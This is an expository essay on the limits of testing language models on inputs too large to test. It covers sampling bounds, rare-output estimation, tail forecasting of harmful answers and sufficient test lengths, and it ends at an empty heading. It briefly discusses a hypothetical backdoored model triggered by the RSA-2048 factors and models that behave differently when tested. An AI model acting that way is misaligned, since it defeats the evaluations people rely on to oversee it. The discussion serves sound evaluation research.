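# What can be established about an AI model's behaviour on inputs too large to test

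## Four ways an input can be too large to test

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine its behaviour, and no programmer wrote down the rule those weights follow. Developers, customers and government evaluators therefore learn how a model behaves mostly by running it on examples. These examples cover a tiny part of the input space, the set of all inputs the model can accept. Some of the remaining inputs are so long, expensive or hard to construct that nobody will run them, but people who rely on the model may still want to know how it would behave on them.

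The problem is older than AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a computer's circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers was correct. The circuit accepts 2^54 pairs, about 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its owner needed it to be right for every pair because nobody could say in advance which ones would come up. The owner of a language model has the same problem with a much larger number of possible inputs.

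### How many prompts there are

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The tokens come from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. Most of the Claude models it lists have a window of one million tokens, and the rest have 200,000.

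Vocabulary sizes differ between models, so the estimates here use a round figure of 100,000 tokens. Each position in a prompt (the text a user submits) can hold any of these 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^n = 10^(5n) possible prompts of n tokens. That gives 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of a 15-word sentence, and 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text.

A laboratory that had run a million tests a second since the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, would have completed about 4 × 10^23 tests by now. That is enough to try every prompt of four tokens and about 4% of the prompts of five. Each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000, so a computer a billion times faster would increase the length of prompt the laboratory could test by less than two tokens.

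Physics puts a ceiling on any such effort. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary logical operations in its whole history. His starting point is the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits the number of operations a physical system can perform per second to 2E/πħ, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd then takes the energy of all the matter within the horizon, the region from which information could have reached us. With matter density ρ, speed of light c and age of the universe t, the energy density is ρc² and the volume roughly c³t³. Dividing the total energy by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the number performed so far:

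operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ ≈ 10^120

The estimate leaves out factors of ten or so. Including the energy of gravity only doubles it, though Lloyd does this provisionally because there is no quantum theory of gravity.

If running a model on one prompt took a single elementary operation, 10^120 operations would cover every prompt of 24 tokens. A real run takes far more. At an assumed 10^12 operations per run, the universe could have tested every 21-token prompt and one in a hundred of the 22-token prompts. It also could not have stored the results. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe can hold about 10^90 bits, too few to record a pass or fail for each 20-token prompt, though his figure rises to about 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too. Actual computers are far below these limits. Around 2001, Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate that all man-made computers had performed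 10^31 operations over the preceding two years. Even a millionfold growth since then would add little more than one token to the length of prompt they could test exhaustively.

Even without the gibberish that makes up nearly all of these prompts, there are too many to test. Nobody needs a guarantee about random strings of tokens, so it is fair to leave them out. Suppose that just ten tokens would plausibly continue a text at each point. There would still be 10^20 sensible prompts of 20 tokens, which would take the laboratory about three million years to test, and 10^1000 of 1,000 tokens. Excluding gibberish raises the ceiling from about two dozen tokens to about 120, the length of a single paragraph.

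### Too many, too costly, impossible to construct, or out of range

Each input counted above is short, easy to write and quick to run. The only obstacle is that there are too many to run them all, and advances in hardware can remove that obstacle when the input space is small. At a billion multiplications a second, one machine could test Dijkstra's 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand machines could do it in about five hours. Testing a multiplier on every pair of 64-bit numbers would take one such machine about 10^22 years.

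A single input can also be too long or too expensive to run. At a flat price per input token, one prompt that fills a million-token window costs as much as 50,000 prompts of 20 tokens. Longer tests also matter more because, according to Anthropic, accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

Testing becomes impractical for systems that run for a long time. Anthropic's compaction feature summarises the earlier parts of a conversation so that it can continue past the context window's limit. Each call to the model stays within the window, but the total text the system takes in has no fixed limit. Such a system might keep a large company's books for a decade and take in 10^12 tokens of invoices and correspondence. At 10,000 tokens a second, a single test on that much text would take more than three years, and it would show how the system behaves on only one possible decade of records.

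Other inputs are short and take little compute to run, but nobody can construct them. The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as part of a factoring challenge. The number is the product of two primes, which nobody has made public. In the example, a model behaves badly only when its input contains those two primes. Such an input would be a few hundred tokens long, and a single multiplication would confirm that it contained the right primes. A tester who had read the weights and understood exactly what triggers the bad behaviour still could not write the input.

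Factoring has advanced quickly, so this example depends on the date. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number of about 862 bits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, at an estimated cost of $414,000. It used a known algorithm whose difficulty rises too steeply with size for anyone to simply extrapolate from 862 bits to 2,048. Later that month, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, an 896-bit number.

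Whether an input can be constructed depends on who is testing and when. In late November, for example, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) found that no company had shown public proof. The newspaper also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard of cryptographic breakthroughs at AI laboratories but did not know whether they concerned breaking encryption or proving something about its security. If a laboratory does hold the factors, its staff could write the fatal prompt today, while outside testers could not.

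The RSA-2048 example is contrived, but there are other inputs that nobody can now supply, such as a genuine newspaper from 2040 or the output of a computer that has not been built. A tester can forge these, but the forgery may differ from the real input in some detail that affects the model's behaviour. Sometimes nobody knows whether the input exists. For example, a model might misbehave only on a text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit number that a standard formula computes from any text) consists entirely of zeroes. Cryptographers expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it.

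Finally, an input can be longer than the model's context window. If a token holds three digits, a request to add two numbers of three million digits each takes two million tokens. Anthropic's API rejects any input longer than the window with the error "prompt is too long", so the model produces no sum. Some chat applications drop the oldest text to make room, and compaction replaces it with a summary. In both cases, the model answers a shorter input than the original.

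Claims about such inputs need to distinguish the deployed model from the idealised model. The deployed model is the actual system, which has a finite context window and rounds numbers because its arithmetic has finite precision. The idealised model is the mathematical function that the same weights would define if inputs could be of any length. For many designs this function is easy to write down, because the model applies the same weights and formula at every position. A claim that a model "has learned to add numbers of any length" can only be about the idealised model. The deployed model has no behaviour on a three-million-digit sum that doesn't fit in its context window, though it might acquire one if the developer enlarged the window.

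The deployed model's input space is therefore finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens, it contains roughly 10^5,000,000 prompts. Given enough time, someone could run them all, which is not true of the idealised model's inputs.

### A test needs a right answer to compare with

Running a model on an input shows what it does. To judge whether the output is correct, the tester also needs a specification, which states exactly what counts as correct behaviour, and a way to compare the output with it. Whatever tells the tester whether an output is correct is usually called a test oracle. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, examined the common assumption that testers have one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether an output is correct would take the tester an extraordinary amount of time. She thought many ordinary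 programs were like this. People often write a program because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with.

A large input makes the oracle problem worse, because it is harder to tell whether the model's output is correct. A report that nearly fills a million-token window runs to roughly 750,000 words. A model may summarise it in a minute or so, but a person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read the original before judging whether the summary left out anything important. Short inputs can have the same problem, since nobody can yet mark an answer to a one-line question about next year's inflation rate. It also doesn't affect every input that is too large for testers to solve themselves. No tester can find the factors of RSA-2048, but they would be trivial to check if a model produced them.

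One remedy is to have a second, independently written program answer the same question, then look at where the two disagree. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence when both programs are language models that were trained on much the same text, since they may well make the same mistakes.

Even with a perfect oracle, passing a test on one input does not by itself establish how a system behaves on others. Bernot (1991) argued that a set of tests for conventional software can be evaluated only together with an oracle and some hypotheses about the program, which are needed to infer from passed tests that the program is correct. One such hypothesis might be that a program treats all positive numbers alike, so that a test on 7 can stand in for a test on 7,000. A programmer can often support such a hypothesis by reading the code. A language model has no comparable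 code to read, so hypotheses that extend results from short prompts to long ones need some other support.

### What the evidence is supposed to establish

How much this matters depends on the claim being made. A universal claim is a claim that a model behaves correctly on every input of a stated kind, for example that it correctly adds any two numbers of up to 50 digits. A single failure refutes it. A distributional claim is a claim that a model fails with at most a stated probability on inputs drawn from a stated source, for example that it mishandles at most one in 10,000 of the questions that customers send to a bank. A claim about one answer, for example that a particular sum is right or a particular proof is valid, is narrower than either and can be true even if the model is wrong about nearly everything else.

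A distributional claim can hold even when the corresponding universal claim has an enormous number of counterexamples. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10^80 of the 10^100 prompts that are 20 tokens long. Its failure rate on prompts drawn uniformly from that set is one in 10^20, so a laboratory running a million random tests a second for a year would have about one chance in three million of seeing a failure. For many purposes, a failure rate that low is as good as zero. But it gives no assurance if someone is searching for the bad prompts, or if one of them is a phrase that people use every day, because the inputs are then no longer drawn from the distribution that the claim describes.

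Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made a similar distinction based on the stakes. Developers want good average performance when no single action can be catastrophic, but they need to avoid worst-case failures when catastrophic outcomes are possible. For the second case, the researchers proposed adversarial training, in which an adversary generates inputs that make the model fail and the developers train the model on them. This goes well beyond random sampling, but it covers only inputs the adversary can construct, which excludes the RSA-2048 prompt.

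There are three ways to support such claims. Testing means running the model on particular inputs and judging the outputs with an oracle. Proof means deducing a statement about the outputs from an exact description of the model, so that the statement covers inputs nobody has run. Extrapolation means inferring the model's behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones, assuming the two sets of inputs are alike in the respects that matter.

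Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show their ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out two exceptions. If the set of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them amounts to a proof, and even if it is infinite, tests can establish the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. But most language model systems choose each output token partly at random, so one good response doesn't show that the next response to the same prompt will be good unless the tester also fixes the randomness.

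The methods available depend on why the inputs can't be tested. When there are too many inputs to test them all, a modest random sample can still bound the failure rate, and so support a distributional claim. When nobody can construct the input, no sample will include it, so a tester has to rely on proof or extrapolation. The deployed model produces no outputs for inputs longer than its context window, so evidence about those inputs can only concern the idealised model. Some philosophers doubt that a claim about cases nobody could ever check has any definite content.

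## What a finite sample of tests supports

A modest random sample can bound a model's failure rate even when it covers almost none of the input space. Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from some source, such as the questions that customers send to a bank, and the model handles every one correctly. Let p be the model's true failure rate on prompts from that source. If the draws are independent, all n prompts pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is small when p is large. At the 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The values that survive satisfy

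(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p can be at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all the tests pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% after 300 tests, and below three in a million after a million tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If there was a single failure, the 3 becomes 4.7 for 95% confidence.

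This calculation does not depend on the size of the input space. A million passes give the same bound whether the source can produce 10^100 different prompts or 10^5000, so sampling is useful even where exhaustive testing is impossible. But the calculation assumes that the test oracle is never wrong. If the oracle detects only half of the model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of three in a million means 3,000 failures a day. A model that has passed a million tests could fail that often or never fail, since passing the tests is consistent with either. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three billion passes, which equals three days of the service's traffic. A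 large company could afford to run that many prompts, but someone would also have to judge the answers. At a minute each, that would take one person about 5,700 years of round-the-clock work.

### What the tester believed beforehand

A tester who always applies the rule of three will wrongly exclude the true failure rate p at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that p is below 3/n with 95% probability. To put a probability on the model's future behaviour, the tester also needs a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p before any tests.

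The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n passes, Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior by (1 − p)^n, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next N inputs all pass is the average of (1 − p)^N over this density:

∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+N) dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

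Under a uniform prior on its failure rate, a model that has passed a million tests will almost certainly pass the next one, and has about an even chance of passing all of the next million. For the next billion, the chance is about 0.001. It falls towards zero as the number of further inputs grows, so under this prior no number of passes supports the claim that the model will never fail.

That result follows partly from the prior itself. A uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the single value p = 0 gets none, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose instead that the tester gives "never fails" a probability c and spreads the rest uniformly. After n passes, the probability that the model never fails is

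c / (c + (1 − c)/(n + 1))

If a tester initially gives the model a 1% chance of being perfect (c = 1%), a million passes raise that to 99.99%. The chance that the next billion inputs all pass is also about 99.99%, and it stays there however many more inputs follow. Even a tester who started at one chance in a million would, after the same million passes, think the model about as likely to be perfect as not.

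This conclusion is too easy to reach because the tester compared perfection only with a uniform spread of failure rates, nearly all of which are high enough for a million tests to expose. Suppose a more careful tester gives 1% to "never fails", 1% to "fails once in a billion" and spreads the other 98% uniformly. A perfect model is certain to pass a million tests, and a model that fails once in a billion passes them 99.9% of the time. After a million passes, these two possibilities therefore have a probability of about 50% each, and the uniform part has almost none. The chance of a billion further passes is now about 68%. The evidence is the same as before, and the result differs only because this tester gave separate weight to a very small failure rate.

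A tester who wants to claim more than the sample supports needs an independent reason to expect perfection. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered several possible reasons. One is the record of the developer's methods. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, then under a uniform prior the next product has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, which is too high for someone who needs near-certainty. Another possible reason is a proof that the program is correct, but proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product, which may differ from the product in use.

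The randomness in most language models' outputs is a further reason to doubt that p is exactly zero. The standard formula for choosing a token gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so any prompt has some chance of producing any answer unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens or rounding removes them. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that its developer had trained to refuse them. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. A prior that favours "never fails" is easier to defend for a narrow task, such as addition, with the randomness switched off, and then only if someone has a reason to think that the weights carry out the right procedure.

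### Failure rates near 10^-9 an hour

Safety engineers ran into these limits with aircraft software. Aviation authorities commonly require fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

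They calculated that if every failure rate per hour is equally plausible at the start, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. This is the earlier formula with hours in place of inputs. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, so an even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior can make up for less testing, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after a failure-free 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that gives this result, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test.

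Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion without using priors. In their example, a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 10^10 hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing ten thousand copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

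This obstacle is smaller for language models because copies of them are much cheaper than flight computers. A million copies would cut the wait to just over a year. The requirement is also easier to test when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which takes one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because a flight-control program takes ten or more inputs a second. The case could matter for a model that someone consults once a day on a high-stakes decision, if the tester can supply hundreds of millions of realistic inputs and judge the answers.

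They also examined two ways to get by with less testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would meet the flight requirement of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Rarer bugs take longer to appear, so each improvement takes longer than the one before.

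The other approach is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. Butler and Finelli objected that testing could not establish this independence. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Dependence is harder to notice when failures are rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would report a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 an hour, more than 300 times too low.

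### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling is one method that can estimate failure rates well below what plain sampling would detect. The tester draws prompts from a source where failures are more common, then corrects the estimate for the difference between that source and the real one. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in a million, and a model fails on a tenth of the prompts that contain it and on no others. Plain sampling would need about ten million prompts to find one failure. A tester who adds the word to half of the prompts would find about 50 failures in 1,000. Because prompts with the word are now 500,000 times as common as in the real source, each failure is counted as 1/500,000 of a failure, which gives the correct rate of one in ten million.

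In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a randomly generated prompt would make a model choose a particular token as its next output. They used very small models with one, two or four layers. To get the true answers, they ran each model on 2^32 prompts (about four billion) from each of eight artificial sources. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each method a budget of 2^16 runs (about 65,000), which is too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall.

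The method must find some inputs that cause the failure. If nobody can construct such an input, as with a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048, the method returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their main version splits the activations from each of n runs into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which produces n² artificial cases. Some of these may produce the rare output even though no real case did. The estimate is sound only if the two parts vary independently.

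Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs may be unreliable in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens in the same setting as an earlier comparison of these methods, while recombination tended to give estimates that were too high. They also criticised the earlier comparison for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester who needed the method would not have.

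An alternative to recombination breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 10^-9. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. The new method also samples from a curve fitted to the observed activations, so its accuracy depends on the fit. An activation pattern that arises only on some very unusual input would be missing from both the observed activations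 and the curve.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models, but used it to estimate how often random sampling from the model would produce a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. To make such answers common, they altered the model's activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 10^-4, and across their tests they matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the weights. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

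All of these methods are hard to validate. A researcher can check an estimate only by drawing enough samples to measure the true rate, which is possible only where the method is not strictly needed. Angell and colleagues checked theirs against 10,000 plain samples per prompt, too few to measure probabilities far below 10^-4. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which is unusually explicit about this limit, presents RARETRAP, a method for estimating how often severe behaviour occurs under a stated distribution of prompts, including in commercial models accessible only through an API. The researchers found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where they ran both, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

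### Extrapolating the tail

A developer may care less about any one prompt than about the worst prompt that will turn up after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how bad that prompt will be from a much smaller test. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the bad behaviour. These probabilities vary between prompts even when no answer in the test was bad, and the researchers used the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

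One forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fits a straight line and extends it. The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The forecast is then 10^-2.67, about 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^-1.78, about 1.7%, for 100,000.

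The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most cases, this was the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the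 time.

The forecasts were more accurate when the researchers predicted how often the model would give a high probability to a telltale keyword, such as an ingredient. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3 and 4 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The highest scores again often followed a straight line, though not for every substance.

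The straight-line forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They also assume the test is large enough that its ten highest scores lie in the tail. The forecast can fail if the worst queries in deployment work by a different mechanism from the worst queries in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the fitted line would not account for the phrase. A deployment of 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of containing at least one.

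For the same reason, successful extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude is limited evidence about longer extrapolations. The researchers expect that the method could extend to deployments of billions of queries, but they had no way to check. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that, for software in general, experiments can refute a reliability model where failures are common enough to observe but cannot confirm it where they are too rare.

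Angell and colleagues made a more modest forecast. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 queries in all, and used a random 30% to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but they covered a set only a little over twice the size of the sample. Almost every request would also have had paraphrases in both sets, so the unseen queries closely resembled the measured ones.

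### Results hold only for the source of the inputs

Every bound and forecast above applies only to inputs from the source the tester sampled. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly between sites running the same software. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

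A small change in wording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is far too small for the researchers to have checked by direct sampling, so a tester who sampled only the original wording would have had little reason to expect harmful answers.

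A test result carries over to a new source of prompts if the two sources are close enough. Suppose no prompt is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing. Then the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the rate in testing, because each failing prompt contributes at most k times as much. With k = 100, the bound after a million passes rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. This bound is still useful, but it requires knowing k. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses.

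An attacker who repeatedly sends one failing prompt can make k very large. A model that responds to signs of being tested can also behave differently in deployment on the same questions. If the test source never produces a certain kind of prompt, no finite k exists. Passing any number of tests on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens therefore gives no bound on the failure rate at 500,000 tokens.

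## Finite tests that settle behaviour at every length

The statistical bounds do not cover lengths the tester never sampled, because they use no information about how the model works. A tester who knows what kind of machine the model is, and roughly how large it is, can sometimes draw conclusions about those lengths too. Some kinds of machine have a sufficient test length, which means that a machine that is correct on every input up to that length must also be correct on every longer input. A finite number of tests can then prove that the machine is correct on all inputs.

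### Machines with a limited number of states

The clearest example is the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. Two states are enough to check whether a binary string of any length has an even number of 1s.

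Suppose the specification is an automaton with n states, and the machine under test is an automaton with at most m. If the two give the same answer on every string of up to n + m − 2 symbols, they give the same answer on every string.

To see why, pool the states of both machines and sort them into groups. At step 0, accepting states go in one group and all other states in another. At each later step, two states stay together only if every symbol leads from them to states that were together at the previous step. After k steps, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols produces different answers from them. If some step splits no group, the next step applies the same test to the same groups, so no later step splits one either. The sorting starts with two groups, can never produce more than n + m, and adds at least one group at every step until it stops. It must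 therefore stop within n + m − 2 steps. If the two starting states are still together by then, no string of any length can separate them. (If every state is accepting, or none is, the machines agree trivially.)

If a specification has three states and an unknown machine has at most five, testing all 127 binary strings of length 6 or less, including the empty string, is enough to establish whether they agree on every input. Testing only up to length 5 can miss a difference. Suppose the specification rejects a string when its length leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, and the machine rejects it when its length leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 on division by 5. Up to length 5, both reject only strings of length 1 and 4, but at length 6 the specification accepts and the machine rejects.

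The number of tests grows quickly with the number of states the machine might have. If it may have as many as 50, the tester needs every binary string up to length 51, about 4.5 × 10^15 of them. Running them all at a million tests a second would take more than 140 years.

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a method that needs fewer tests. For each state of the specification, the tester picks a string that leads there, extends it by each possible symbol, and then adds short endings that together tell all the specification's states apart. If the specification has 50 states and the machine has no more than that, about 5,000 binary strings are enough, whereas exhaustive testing up to length 98 would take about 6 × 10^29. But each extra state the machine might have multiplies the number of tests roughly by the number of symbols, so the method helps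 little when the machine could be much larger than its specification.

No test can establish the limit on the number of states. A machine with 1,000 states could count symbols, behave correctly for the first 900 and reject everything after that. The limit has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how much memory the machine has.

A deployed language model with its randomness switched off is also a finite automaton, if we treat the text in its context window as its state. With a million-token window it has roughly 10^5,000,000 states, so the test length that the theorem guarantees is sufficient is far longer than the window. A useful result for language models would have to use more of their structure than the number of states.

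### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of functions as the smallest L such that any two different functions in the class differ on some input of length L or less. The definition covers automata, grammars and simplified transformers. If the specification and the model both belong to the class, testing every input up to length L shows whether they agree at every length. For automata with at most c states, L is at most 2c − 2, which is the earlier bound with n = m = c.

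The definition is useful only for a class with a limit on size. No test length is sufficient for the class of all rules that accept a finite number of strings, because two such rules can agree on every tested string and differ on a longer one. A class that contains only rules with a description of at most c symbols is finite. Each pair of different rules in it differs on some shortest string, and the length complexity is the length of the longest of these shortest strings.

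A sufficient test length therefore always exists once the size is limited, but it may be impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute an upper bound on this length for every size limit c if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions in the class define the same function.

Given a computable bound, an algorithm can decide whether two functions are the same by running both on every input up to the bound and checking whether they ever differ. Conversely, suppose an algorithm can decide whether two functions are the same. It can then go through all pairs of descriptions up to size c, discard the pairs that define the same function, and run each remaining pair on longer and longer inputs until the outputs differ. The length complexity is the length of the longest input needed for any pair.

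For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, so there is no computable bound on the tests needed. A tester who knew that a grammar had at most 1,000 symbols would know that some finite set of tests settles its behaviour, but would have no general method for knowing when to stop.

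### A short string in place of a long one

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads score each earlier token and average the tokens' lists, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, looked for sufficient test lengths by comparing long strings with short ones. Let f be the model, g the target it should match, and x a string too long to test. Suppose there is a short string z that has nearly the same effect as x on both. If tests have shown that f and g nearly agree on all short strings, then

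f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x)

and the model is nearly right on x, although nobody has run it on x. The difficulty is to prove that a suitable z always exists.

The proof covers one-layer limit transformers, which are idealised transformers with no maximum input length. In these models, the weight of a token relative to the highest-scoring one is N^(−d), where N is the length of the input and d is the gap between their scores. If the arithmetic rounds anything up to 2^(−p) to zero, and the smallest nonzero gap is γ, then every token below the highest score has zero weight once N reaches 2^(p/γ). Attention then takes a plain average over the tokens that tie for the highest score, so the output depends roughly on the proportions of different tokens among them. If those tokens are 60% "a" and 40% "b" in a string of ten million, five tokens can reproduce the proportions. The full construction is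 harder because the two transformers, f and g, may attend to different tokens, and the shorter string z has to preserve the proportions for both.

The resulting test length is at most of the order of the larger of two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and M²Δ^7s^6τ²/ε²

M measures the size of the weights, s is the vocabulary size, and ε is the error allowed on the tested strings. The model's information about position repeats every Δ tokens, apart from effects limited to the last τ tokens. With p = 16 and γ = 1, the first quantity is 65,536. Halving γ raises it to about 4.3 billion. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor s^6 alone is 10^30. This is an upper bound, so a much shorter length may be enough, but relying on one would require a better proof.

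Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two-layer limit transformers with exact arithmetic. They draw the short string at random from a specially designed distribution and show that at least one possible draw works. Both results concern approximate agreement, so they are better suited to models that output a number than to tasks where a small error makes a right answer wrong.

### Transformers that can count

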